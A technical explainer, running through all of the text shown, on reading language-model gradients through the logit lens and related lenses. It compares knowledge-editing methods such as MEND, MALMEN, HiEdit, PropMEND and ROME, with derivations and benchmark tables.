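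Both matrices are linear layers, so each has its own x and δ. For W₁, x comes from the residual stream and has 1,024 entries, while δ has 4,096. For W₂, x has 4,096 entries and δ has 1,024. The output matrix can only be applied to vectors with 1,024 entries, the size of the residual stream, so Katz and colleagues translate x for W₁ and δ for W₂. The other two factors have one entry per neuron and cannot be translated directly into words.

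For the six-token prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", this leaves six vectors to read per matrix. To check that they hadn't missed anything important, Katz and colleagues also projected each of the 4,096 columns of one W₂ gradient. The columns with the largest norms were almost identical, up to sign, to the error at the final token, and those with the smallest norms were too close to zero to have any effect.

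### The logit lens

The output matrix E has one row eₖ for each token k, called the token's embedding. After the last layer, the model normalises h and takes its dot product with every row, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recounts that the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020 to apply the same steps to vectors from the middle of GPT-2. This method, the logit lens, treats every layer as refining a provisional guess about the next token, and ranks the vocabulary by that guess.

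The tokens to read are at the top of the ranking for x but at the bottom for δ, because gradient descent subtracts δ and so promotes tokens with very low scores. In GPT-2, the ranking for −δ is not exactly the reverse of the ranking for δ, because the final normalisation adds a fixed bias vector that stays the same when the input changes sign.

### The error at the output

For a single target token, the usual loss is −log p_target, where p_target is the probability the model gives it. In terms of the logits s, this is

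L = −s_target + log Σₖ exp(sₖ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to sₖ is pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the target alone. The error at the logits is therefore pₖ for every other token and p_target − 1 for the target. The output matrix is a linear layer too, so the error passes back through its transpose. If we ignore the final normalisation, the error at the last residual-stream vector is

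δ = Σₖ pₖeₖ − e_target.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same expression for models that process images. The sum is the average embedding, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and the formula subtracts the target's embedding from it. If the model gives "Barcelona" nearly all the probability and the target is "Paris", then −δ is close to e_Paris − e_Barcelona. If the model gives the target nearly all the probability, δ is close to zero.

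As an example of applying the lens to this vector, consider a toy vocabulary of four tokens whose embeddings have three entries each. Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. If the target is "Paris", then δ = (−0.9, 0, 0.9).

| Token | Embedding | Probability | Weight in δ | Score eₖ·δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| turtle | (0, 1, 0) | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
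| France | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | about 0 | about 0 | −0.72 |
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

"France" contributes nothing to δ but ranks next to last because its embedding overlaps with that of "Paris". Related words may therefore appear in a projected gradient simply because their embeddings are close together.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examines how the output matrix changes the error in GPT-2 models for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the target is "May", the training signal also reinforces "Shall", "Can", "Might" and "Must", although "May" is a month here. Spelling variants and fragments of "Wayne" receive almost as much gradient as "Wayne" itself. For "1907", the strongest tokens include "metry" and "amon", which seem unrelated.

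Some distortion is unavoidable because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its residual stream has far fewer dimensions. According to *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), only a small part of the logit error's length may reach the last residual-stream vector. The rest still trains the output matrix, and the paper's experiments do not show that this loss harms the other layers.

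### How the error reaches earlier layers

A block's output is its input plus what the block computes, h + B(h). The error at the input is therefore the error at the output plus a correction that passes back through B. At the final token, the error reaching each block is the vector derived earlier plus the corrections from all later blocks. W₂ writes directly into the residual stream, so its δ is the error in the stream at that point.

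When the loss covers only the final prediction, errors reach earlier tokens through attention. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, show that the backward pass implicitly computes its own attention matrix. They inserted this matrix into the forward pass, which changed the model's behaviour without altering its weights.

The derivation leaves out normalisation, biases and position information. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these may affect the interpretation, but say that including them would add extra terms. In GPT-2, the derivative of the final normalisation rescales each entry of the error by a learned factor and removes two directions from a space of at least 768 dimensions, so the true error is only approximately the weighted sum of embeddings.

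### Imprint and shift

A gradient step changes row j of W₁ by −ηδⱼx and column j of W₂ by −ηxⱼδ, where x and δ are each matrix's own input and error. The step therefore adds a multiple, positive or negative, of the input from the residual stream to every row of W₁ and of the error to every column of W₂.

When the same input enters again, the output of W₁ shifts by −η‖x‖²δ, as in any linear layer, so neuron j responds more strongly if δⱼ is negative and less strongly if it is positive. In W₂, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by −ηxⱼ²δ. Because xⱼ is squared, every neuron with a nonzero activation moves the output in the same direction. GPT-2's activation function allows small negative values. When a neuron's activation is negative, the update subtracts "Paris" from its column, and multiplying this change by the negative activation moves the output towards "Paris".

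Katz and colleagues call the change to W₁ the imprint and the change to W₂ the shift. They describe a network as storing a fact by marking the input in W₁ and moving the output of W₂ towards the target. But the update to W₂ also imprints its input, the pattern of active neurons, and the update to W₁ also shifts its output along its own δ. The names describe the factor of each update that the logit lens can translate. The formulas also treat each matrix separately, but a real step on both would change the input to W₂ too.

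### What the projections show

In GPT-2 Small, Katz and colleagues edited the prompt "Obama grew up in" towards the answer "Paris" and projected δ for W₂ onto the vocabulary at every token and layer. "Paris" was the lowest-ranked token in most layers, and some of the other tokens that came up were related to it, such as "Macron". In the top layers, the only sizeable δ vectors gave "Paris". Some results in the lower layers were hard to explain.

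Within one layer, some factors can translate into clearer words than others, as the Messi prompt shows. At layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, x for W₁ gave "football" and "golf" at the token "plays", and "Team" at the token "for". These words would have been the same for any target, since the forward pass computes x without using the target. For W₂, the error at "for" gave "Paris" and "Copenhagen", and the much smaller error at "plays" gave "Paris" and "hotels". The error at "Messi" was as large as the one at "for", but its lowest-ranked tokens were the fragments "vu", "igmat" and "tain".

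In one edit to Llama 2-7B, the highest-ranked tokens in δ at the final token included "Barcelona" and "Argentina", which had been the model's top two predictions, and "Paris" was second from the bottom. When the edit changed Eddy Cue's employer from Apple to the BBC, "Apple" appeared at the top and "BBC" was third from the bottom. In most of the 100 CounterFact edits, the original answer was less informative, because the models got about 84% of the prompts wrong before editing, usually by predicting a word such as "a" or "the".

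Katz and colleagues averaged the norm of δ over these prompts in GPT-2 XL to see where the gradient concentrates. The average was large at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the final token around the second quarter of the layers, and close to zero nearly everywhere else. They suggest that the changes at the subject alter the information that attention later carries to the end of the prompt. The norms of x showed no such pattern.

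The target consistently ranked among the least probable tokens when the error at the final token was projected, and generally did for the errors at other tokens too. The exceptions were mostly in the first and last layers, where many errors are very short. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a small constant to the variance before dividing by its square root, so it cannot bring a very short vector up to normal length. The fixed bias then determines the result, so the lens returns the same tokens as for a zero vector. Katz and colleagues found that scaling δ to a standard length first made the target visible in more places. But scaling also makes a negligible part of the update look as important as any other, so a reader has to check the original norms too.

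### Replacing δ with the target's embedding

If δ at the final token is mostly the target's embedding with a minus sign, it should be possible to edit a model without a backward pass. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call forward pass shifting. They run the prompt once, record the input x to one W₂ matrix at the final token, and change the matrix to

W₂ + ηe_targetxᵀ.

When the answer is several tokens long, they used only the first. They compared the method with the established editors MEND, ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact cases in GPT-2 XL. MEND uses a trained network to transform the gradient's factors, ROME solves for a rank-one change to a single W₂, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers.

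An edit succeeds if the target becomes the model's top prediction. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score is the accuracy on similar prompts whose answers should stay the same. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
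| Unedited model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% | 93.7 |

Forward pass shifting matched ROME on the edited prompts but did much worse on paraphrases. The neighbourhood scores are low throughout because the unedited model answered only 11.2% of those prompts correctly. Relative to that baseline, forward pass shifting lost nearly half of the correct answers, while ROME lost about 3%. ROME's average perplexity is high because a few edits badly damaged the model.

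Fine-tuning at the same layer is the closest match in the table, with similar scores for success, paraphrase and neighbourhood. This supports the claim that the target's embedding is a good substitute for δ at that depth. However, the test favours the method. Katz and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate that gave the best results on this benchmark. Layer 35 is also late in a 48-layer model, so the embedding passes through only twelve more blocks before the output.

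The poor neighbourhood score follows from the update rule. The edit moves the output for another input x′ by η(x·x′)e_target, so the output for any prompt that activates many of the same neurons also moves towards the new answer. Katz and colleagues give a similar explanation. They present the method as a case study and warn that the results may not clearly distinguish editing knowledge from merely shifting the output.

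*MicroLens* (2026) supports that warning with experiments that add vectors directly to the residual stream. From about the seventh layer onwards, adding a token's logit-lens direction at the last position made the model predict that token for at least 90% of items. The vector passed along the residual connections to the output almost unchanged. Replacing a fact inside the model, by moving the stored vector from the old word's logit-lens direction towards the new one's, succeeded for only 2% of items in one comparison and 16% in another. An edit can therefore make a model produce "Paris" without changing anything it would use to reason about Messi.

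### What the target's presence in δ can prove

The target appears in δ at the final token because of the form of the loss. If the target were "turtle", then "turtle" would appear there even in an untrained network. An untrained network's predictions are nearly uniform, so −δ at the output is the target's embedding minus the average embedding, and the residual connections carry that vector to every block. Finding the target near the output is therefore weak evidence about the concepts a network is learning.

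The location of the large errors is more informative, since the formula for the output doesn't determine it. In GPT-2 XL, they are concentrated at the subject's tokens in the early layers, a pattern that depends on how the trained attention and feed-forward layers process the prompt. Unfortunately, the logit lens works worst in these layers.

The lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the lens's primary limitation, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) summarise the evidence against it in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of internal vectors differ more between layers that are further apart, that the lens favours some tokens regardless of content, and that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. They proposed a "tuned lens",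 which applies a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer.

Katz and colleagues concede that gradients in earlier layers may need a different translation. They kept the plain logit lens because researchers had not agreed on a replacement and the available corrections need their own training. They also address the objection that the lens only correlates with a model's behaviour. They argue that projecting onto token embeddings is justified in later layers because a gradient step there puts those embeddings directly into the weights. This is a good defence of the lens in later layers, but the result in those layers was largely predictable from the loss.

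### Better lenses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduces a lens with a causal basis, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It uses backpropagation to measure how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the final vector at the same and later positions. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one matrix J per layer. The lens multiplies a vector by J before applying the output matrix, so it ranks tokens by how much the vector tends to make the model produce them. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

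The target would still appear by construction if we used such a lens on δ. Because δ is the gradient, adding −ηδ to the residual stream changes the loss by −η‖δ‖² to first order. The loss is −log p_target, so the target's log-probability rises by η‖δ‖². A lens that used the exact derivatives for the same prompt would therefore show −δ promoting the target whenever δ is nonzero, in any layer of any network. The J-lens averages over other prompts, which weakens this guarantee. If it failed to find the target, that would show that the update works only in its own context.

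Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these lenses on finished weight changes. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, took the main directions that training added to matrices writing into the residual stream, and checked how high each lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour. The J++-lens did best. It averages the derivatives separately over groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups that work best on tasks with known intermediate answers. It put a relevant word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens improved the typical rank within layers in 10 settings, but rarely improved the combined ranking, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

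These results concern whole training runs and a recent model, so they may not carry over to a single gradient in GPT-2. A LessWrong post, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did not replicate on GPT-2, the model family used for most of *Backward Lens*.

### Testing for concepts chosen in advance

Vocabulary tokens are a limited set of labels, and many concepts do not correspond to a single word. A possible alternative is sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, so that a few entries add up to any given activation. Existing work has applied them to gradients less than the methods' names suggest. For example, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) point out in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* that the Gradient SAEs method learns its features from activations and uses gradients only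 to rank their influence.

Drechsel and Herbold instead start with a concept and look for one direction that represents it. For gender, they take a sentence whose next word is "she" and compute one gradient with that word as the target and another with "he". They subtract one from the other and average the differences over many sentences. At the output the model's prediction cancels,

(Σₖ pₖeₖ − e_she) − (Σₖ pₖeₖ − e_he) = e_he − e_she,

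so the difference there is the same for every sentence and contains only the two embeddings. Anything further that the direction reveals about gender must come from the layers in between.

One comparison covered directions built from activations, from errors in the residual stream, and from weight gradients, on 15 tasks and ten models. Directions from activations were best at detecting which version of the concept a text contained, while those from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour. Directions from errors in the residual stream provided most of this advantage without any change to the weights. Gradients seem better suited to finding what would alter an output than to describing what a model currently represents.

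A related method, GRADIEND, compresses a whole weight gradient g into one number,

h = tanh(w·g + b),

and learns to turn h back into a weight update. The result is a position on a scale between two options that the researcher has chosen, such as two grammatical forms. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) applies it to German articles and runs into the vanishing error described above: the model often predicts the correct article with such confidence that its gradient is almost zero. The method therefore reads gradients for an incorrect article instead.

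Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, added the kind of control that a list of projected words lacks. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read concepts such as part of speech from the residual stream. The directions that a probe uses form a subspace, and the share of the squared error inside it is

Σ‖Pδ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

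where P projects onto the subspace and the sums run over up to 8,000 token positions. A random subspace with 16 of 2,048 dimensions would contain 1/128 of the total on average. Wang and colleagues divided each share by this random baseline and took the logarithm. They then subtracted the same quantity for a control probe, trained on random labels attached to the same words. They call the difference Concept Energy.

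They measured it at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, for 12 concepts. In the larger model, only 59% of the measurements from the first 32 steps were above zero, but 90% were from step 64 onwards. The first clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This is better evidence of concept learning than finding a target word in its own gradient, because the control removes the effect of memorizing individual words. However, the result describes averages, and squaring discards the sign of δ, so a high value means that the loss is sensitive to a concept's directions but doesn't show which way the update moves along them.

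## What does MEND gain by editing the two factors instead of the whole gradient?

Suppose a language model answers "Theresa May" when asked who the prime minister of the UK is, and its owner wants it to answer "Boris Johnson". Mitchell and colleagues use this example to explain that a good edit should be reliable, general and local. A reliable edit makes the model give the new answer to that question. A general edit makes it also give that answer to rewordings such as "Who is the UK PM?". A local edit leaves answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, unchanged. They measure reliability and generality together as edit success, which is the model's accuracy on the edited question and its rewordings.

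Fine-tuning the model on the one corrected example tends to overfit, and the rank-one structure helps explain why. A gradient step on an input x shifts a layer's output for another input x′ by −ηδ(x·x′), and nothing guarantees that x·x′ is large for rewordings of the example and small for everything else. An editor can improve on this by replacing x with a different vector x̃. Suppose x = (1, 2, 0), a rewording produces the input (0, 1, 1), and an unrelated question produces (2, 0, 0). Both inputs have a dot product of 2 with x, so an ordinary step shifts the layer's output for the unrelated question as much as for the rewording. With x̃ = (0, 2, 1), the dot products are 3 for the rewording and 0 for the unrelated question. Replacing δ with another vector δ̃ changes the direction in which the outputs move.

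### The cost of transforming a gradient

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, had already trained a network to produce edits. Their KnowledgeEditor reads the question, the old answer and the new answer as text, and outputs a scale g and four vectors a, b, c and e. The change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = g((abᵀ) ⊙ G + ceᵀ).

The outer product abᵀ acts as a mask that rescales each entry of the gradient. For a text of several tokens,

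(abᵀ) ⊙ Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ = Σₜ (a ⊙ δₜ)(b ⊙ xₜ)ᵀ,

so the mask rescales every token's factors in the same way. It cannot treat one token differently from another, or use one entry of x to change a different entry.

A more flexible editor that maps the gradient to a new update would be far too large to train, even if the map were linear, because the gradient for a d×d matrix has d² entries. The pair (x, δ) contains the same information in 2d numbers. The table compares the sizes of several linear maps for d = 10,000.

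| Input | Output | Form of the map | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | Whole update | Unrestricted | d⁴ = 10¹⁶ |
| Whole gradient | Pair of vectors | Unrestricted | 2d³ = 2 × 10¹² |
| Whole gradient | Pair of vectors | Rank 100 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Pair of vectors | Pair of vectors | Unrestricted | 4d² = 4 × 10⁸ |
| Pair of vectors | Pair of vectors | Rank 100 | 4 × 10⁶ |

### How MEND makes an edit

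MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) runs the model on the question and the new answer, and stores the input x to each editable matrix at each token. It then backpropagates the loss −log p(answer | question) to get the matching δ. The two vectors can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so MEND normalises each entry to mean zero and variance one over the editor's training data.

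It then joins the two vectors into one vector v and passes it through two small blocks:

h = v + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁v + b) + o₁)

output = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂).

Here σ is ReLU, and the products U₁V₁ and U₂V₂ have low rank, which keeps the number of parameters proportional to d. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, but each layer has its own scales s and offsets o. U₁ and U₂ start at zero, so each block initially returns its input unchanged. The editor therefore starts by outputting a normalised version of the ordinary gradient and learns how to modify it.

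The output splits into a pseudoactivation x̃ and a pseudodelta δ̃, and the edited matrix is

W − α Σₜ δ̃ₜx̃ₜᵀ,

where α is a learned step size for that layer. The sum runs over all the tokens and, when there are several facts to edit, over all the facts. Because MEND transforms each pair before adding them up, it never has to recover the individual vectors from a summed gradient, which is usually impossible. The finished edit contains x̃ and δ̃ instead of x and δ, a complication for anyone who tries to read the fact back from the weights.

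### Training the editor

Each training example consists of a question with a new answer, a rewording of that question and an unrelated question. The new answers only have to be plausible. One example changes the birthplace of the writer Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa.

MEND edits the model with the original question and then computes two losses on the edited model. The edit loss is −log p(new answer | reworded question), which is low when the edit carries over to the new wording. The locality loss measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions on the unrelated question, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. Training minimizes the locality loss plus 0.1 times the edit loss. The gradients pass back through the edited weights to train the editor, while the model's original weights stay fixed.

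The training data therefore define what counts as general and local. Mitchell and colleagues drew the unrelated questions at random and acknowledge that these were often too easy. After one edit taught a model that Opel makes the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. When another edit corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice-president.

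### Results from 2021

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on what were then the largest public models in the GPT and T5 families. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens. The T5 models had to answer questions from zsRE, a collection of short factual questions. The table shows edit success.

| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
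|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On the largest model, MEND barely beat fine-tuning, although it needed only one step and fine-tuning took up to 100. Its advantage was clearer on the GPT models, where it also raised perplexity by less than a third as much as fine-tuning did. Training MEND took less than a day on a single GPU, even for the 11-billion-parameter model.

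KnowledgeEditor worked well on small models with short answers, with a success rate of 0.98 on zsRE. Its success rate was only 0.25 on Wikipedia passages with a small GPT-2 model, compared with 0.86 for MEND. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that a single rank-one mask is too restrictive for a ten-token answer.

High success on these datasets did not carry over to every benchmark: in the CounterFact comparison described earlier, MEND failed on most paraphrases.

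MEND also got worse as the number of simultaneous edits grew. On zsRE with BART, a small model, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25, 0.78 for 75 and 0.67 for 125. The best competing method's success rate fell much faster, to 0.11 for 125 edits.

### Which factor is more useful to transform?

Mitchell and colleagues also trained editors that transform only one of the two vectors and leave the other as it is.

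| Editor | Wikipedia: edit success | Wikipedia: rise in perplexity | zsRE: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforms both | 0.86 | 0.225 | above 0.99 |
| Transforms only δ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
| Transforms only x | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| Both, without normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| Both, with a random start | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |

On the Wikipedia task, transforming δ alone gave most of the benefit in edit success (0.80, compared with 0.86 for transforming both factors), but it damaged the model's other predictions about twice as much. On zsRE the choice hardly mattered. All the experiments used one random seed, so the difference in edit success may partly be chance.

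An editor that transforms only δ still relies on the original x to determine which inputs the edit affects, so the comparison doesn't show that concepts are stored in δ rather than x. The comparison is also uneven, because the parameter counts imply that each reduced editor receives only the vector it transforms. At each position, the forward pass computes x without using the token that the model should produce next, while δ also depends on that token. An editor that receives only x therefore gets information about the new answer only from earlier answer tokens.

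The experiment also can't show which layers hold a fact, because every version edits the feed-forward matrices that Mitchell and colleagues chose in advance. When they edited the attention matrices instead, success on GPT-J fell from 0.88 to 0.54. They note that this may be because feed-forward layers contain most of a model's parameters.

De Cao and colleagues were more hopeful about learning where facts are stored. Their editor concentrated its changes in a few parts of the model, and they suggested using it as a probe to find the components that control factual knowledge. But the parts it changed most were not the ones with the largest gradients, and neither a large edit nor a large gradient in one part of the model proves that the fact is stored there.

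### Editing thousands of facts at once

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, attribute MEND's trouble with many edits to the way it adds them together. Take two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose outputs should move by s₁ and s₂. Suppose each edit uses its own input as the right-hand factor and would produce exactly the intended shift if applied alone. Adding the two edits moves the first output by s₁ + ½s₂ and the second by s₁ + s₂, which is zero if s₂ = −s₁.

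Their method, MALMEN, keeps the pairs (x, δ) and MEND's editor but replaces the sum. It first calculates how far each token's edit would move the output for that token's own input,

sⱼ = −α δ̃ⱼ(x̃ⱼ·xⱼ).

It then finds the single matrix that comes closest to producing all these shifts, with a penalty λ on its size:

ΔW = SXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where S has the shifts as its columns, X has the inputs and I is the identity matrix. With a negligible λ, this gives both outputs in the example exactly the shift they need.

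In MALMEN, the pseudoactivation x̃ⱼ enters the update only through its dot product with xⱼ, and the original inputs determine which other inputs the update affects. The formula fully preserves the learned direction of δ̃. MALMEN's strong performance is consistent with δ being the more useful vector to transform, at least when there are many facts to edit.

With 512 facts on GPT-2, adding the edits together gave a success rate of 52.2% on the original questions, while MALMEN reached 99.7%. Tan and colleagues scaled MALMEN to 16,384 facts on GPT-J, which took 12 hours including training. MALMEN still could not reverse a fact. For example, teaching a model that the capital of France is Paris may not help it say which country Paris is the capital of.

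Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) remove the trained editor in *UltraEdit*. They normalise x and δ using running averages, set each desired shift to −η‖x̄‖²δ̄, where the bars mark the normalised vectors, and solve almost the same least-squares problem. They describe x as the location of an edit and δ as its direction, and report high accuracy after up to two million edits. Much of the benefit of MEND's network for large batches may therefore come from normalising the factors, which was also essential in Mitchell and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

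### Editing facts one after another

MALMEN applies thousands of edits at once, but in practice corrections often arrive one at a time. Each edit moves the model further from the weights on which the editor was trained. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND will eventually lose all ability to edit as edits accumulate, and that MALMEN has the same limitation.

RLEdit addresses this by training the editor on sequences of edits. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), RLEdit's loss covers several previous edits as well as the current one, so the editor learns to preserve the earlier ones. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that selects which layers to change. It takes the same x and δ from every candidate layer as input, scores each layer and keeps about half. A MEND-style or MALMEN-style editor then transforms the factors in the selected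 layers.

They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B with 8,000 zsRE facts, one edit at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Edited questions | Earliest edits | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.6 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| Random layers | 80.1 | 68.0 | 33.6 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 75.2 | 48.4 |

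ROME also collapsed, to 3.3% on the edited questions. HiEdit beats RLEdit mostly in what the model retains. On CounterFact, under a strict measure of accuracy, HiEdit got only 31.7% of the edited questions right and RLEdit 27.9%.

HiEdit selected layer 13 for over 88% of the facts. In a sample of 32 facts, it tended to select layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. These selections are better evidence of where an edit does little harm than of where a fact is stored, because editing random layers taught the model the new answers almost as well, and the choice of layer mainly affected how much the edit disturbed everything else.

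### Carrying an edit to its consequences

A model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister should also know that he is not a private citizen. Mitchell and colleagues note that their tests of generality did not cover such implications, and the losses they used to train the editor did not cover them either.

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) keeps MEND's factorisation but changes the editor's training objective. It applies the edit using a sentence such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", then computes the loss on questions about the consequences of that fact, such as what year the UK's prime minister was born. The editor therefore has to transform x and δ so that the model combines the new fact with what it already knows. PropMEND also takes the gradient from every token of the sentence instead of only the answer, and edits lower layers than MEND did.

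RippleEdit, a dataset about the consequences of edits, includes questions whose answers appear in the edited sentence, which a model can get right by copying, and questions whose answers do not. MEND correctly answered 64.5% of the first kind but only 8.2% of the second, slightly below the unedited model's 9.2%. PropMEND reached 75.7% and 22.4%. Many of the remaining questions concerned obscure people about whom the model knew too little to work out the answer.

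Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset from invented people and companies linked to well-known real-world entities. In one example, they edit the model to teach it that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, then ask it for the currency of the country where he was born. The table shows accuracy in percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. "New" means that the real-world entities, the relations or both did not appear in the editor's training data.

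| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact included in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

When Liu and colleagues trained a version of PropMEND on paraphrases instead of consequences, its accuracy on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. MEND's failure on consequences therefore came largely from its training objective, since an editor with the same factorisation could learn to apply a fact to its consequences.

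However, PropMEND seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of consequence rather than to propagate facts in general. More data and a larger editor almost solved the familiar cases but made no real difference when both the entities and the relations were new. The larger editor had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edited, so factorising the gradient doesn't guarantee a small editor. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits.

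### Editing gradients throughout training

MEND's design is still in use. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that process images. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, uses a related method to change how a model regards everything it learns from a document. Models trained on documents with explicit warnings that the contents are fictional often come to believe the contents anyway, including a claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres.

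Penman's editor modifies the gradients of a LoRA adapter at every training step. For each token, it reads x, δ and the adapter's current output, and produces an outer product for each of the adapter's two matrices. It averages these over the tokens and adds the result to the gradient. Unlike MEND, it receives no target answer. Penman trained it to make a model treat documents as fiction, then applied it to new documents that had no warnings. The resulting model treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of its answers, compared with 22% after ordinary training on documents with warnings. For a made-up dentist, the figures were 76% and 0%.

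When Penman averaged the inputs over the tokens before passing them to the editor, the editor's training diverged. This suggests that keeping each token's factors separate was important, although two other simplifications also made training diverge. If the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the editor, the model no longer learns to treat the documents as fiction.

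## How does a ROME edit differ from a gradient step?

Unlike MEND, which learns from thousands of training edits how to transform the two factors of a gradient, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no such training. It calculates a single outer product that makes one matrix return a chosen output for a chosen input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test whether language models store facts in particular feed-forward layers. Their derivation starts from an old model of memory rather than from gradients, but the resulting formula describes a gradient step with a modified input factor.

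### A matrix as a memory

In 1972, Kohonen and Anderson each described how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. A pair consists of a key k, the pattern that triggers the memory, and a value v, the output it should retrieve. The simplest such matrix is a sum of outer products,

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

Multiplying M by one of the keys gives

Mkⱼ = vⱼ‖kⱼ‖² + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. If the keys are mutually orthogonal and have length one, the sum vanishes and the matrix returns vⱼ exactly, as Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain in *Factual Association*. Otherwise the other values leak into the answer. Take the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, and let the values be the numbers 1 and 2. The matrix is then the single row (2.2, 1.6). It returns 2.2 for the first key and 2.6 for the second.

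Kohonen addressed this by choosing the matrix W that minimizes the total squared error Σᵢ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². In the example, this gives the row (1, 1.75), which returns 1 and 2 as intended. If there are more keys than columns in W, an exact solution usually doesn't exist, and this method spreads the error over the stored pairs.

Irie and colleagues showed that gradient descent also builds up a sum of outer products. The values in that sum are corrections to earlier outputs, whereas an associative memory stores the outputs themselves as values.

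### Two meanings of "key"

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied these terms to feed-forward layers before ROME, but differently. It treats each neuron as one memory, whose key is the neuron's row of W₁ and whose value is the matching column of W₂.

They tested this on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For ten random neurons per layer, they found the 25 training passages that activated the neuron most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the passages often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

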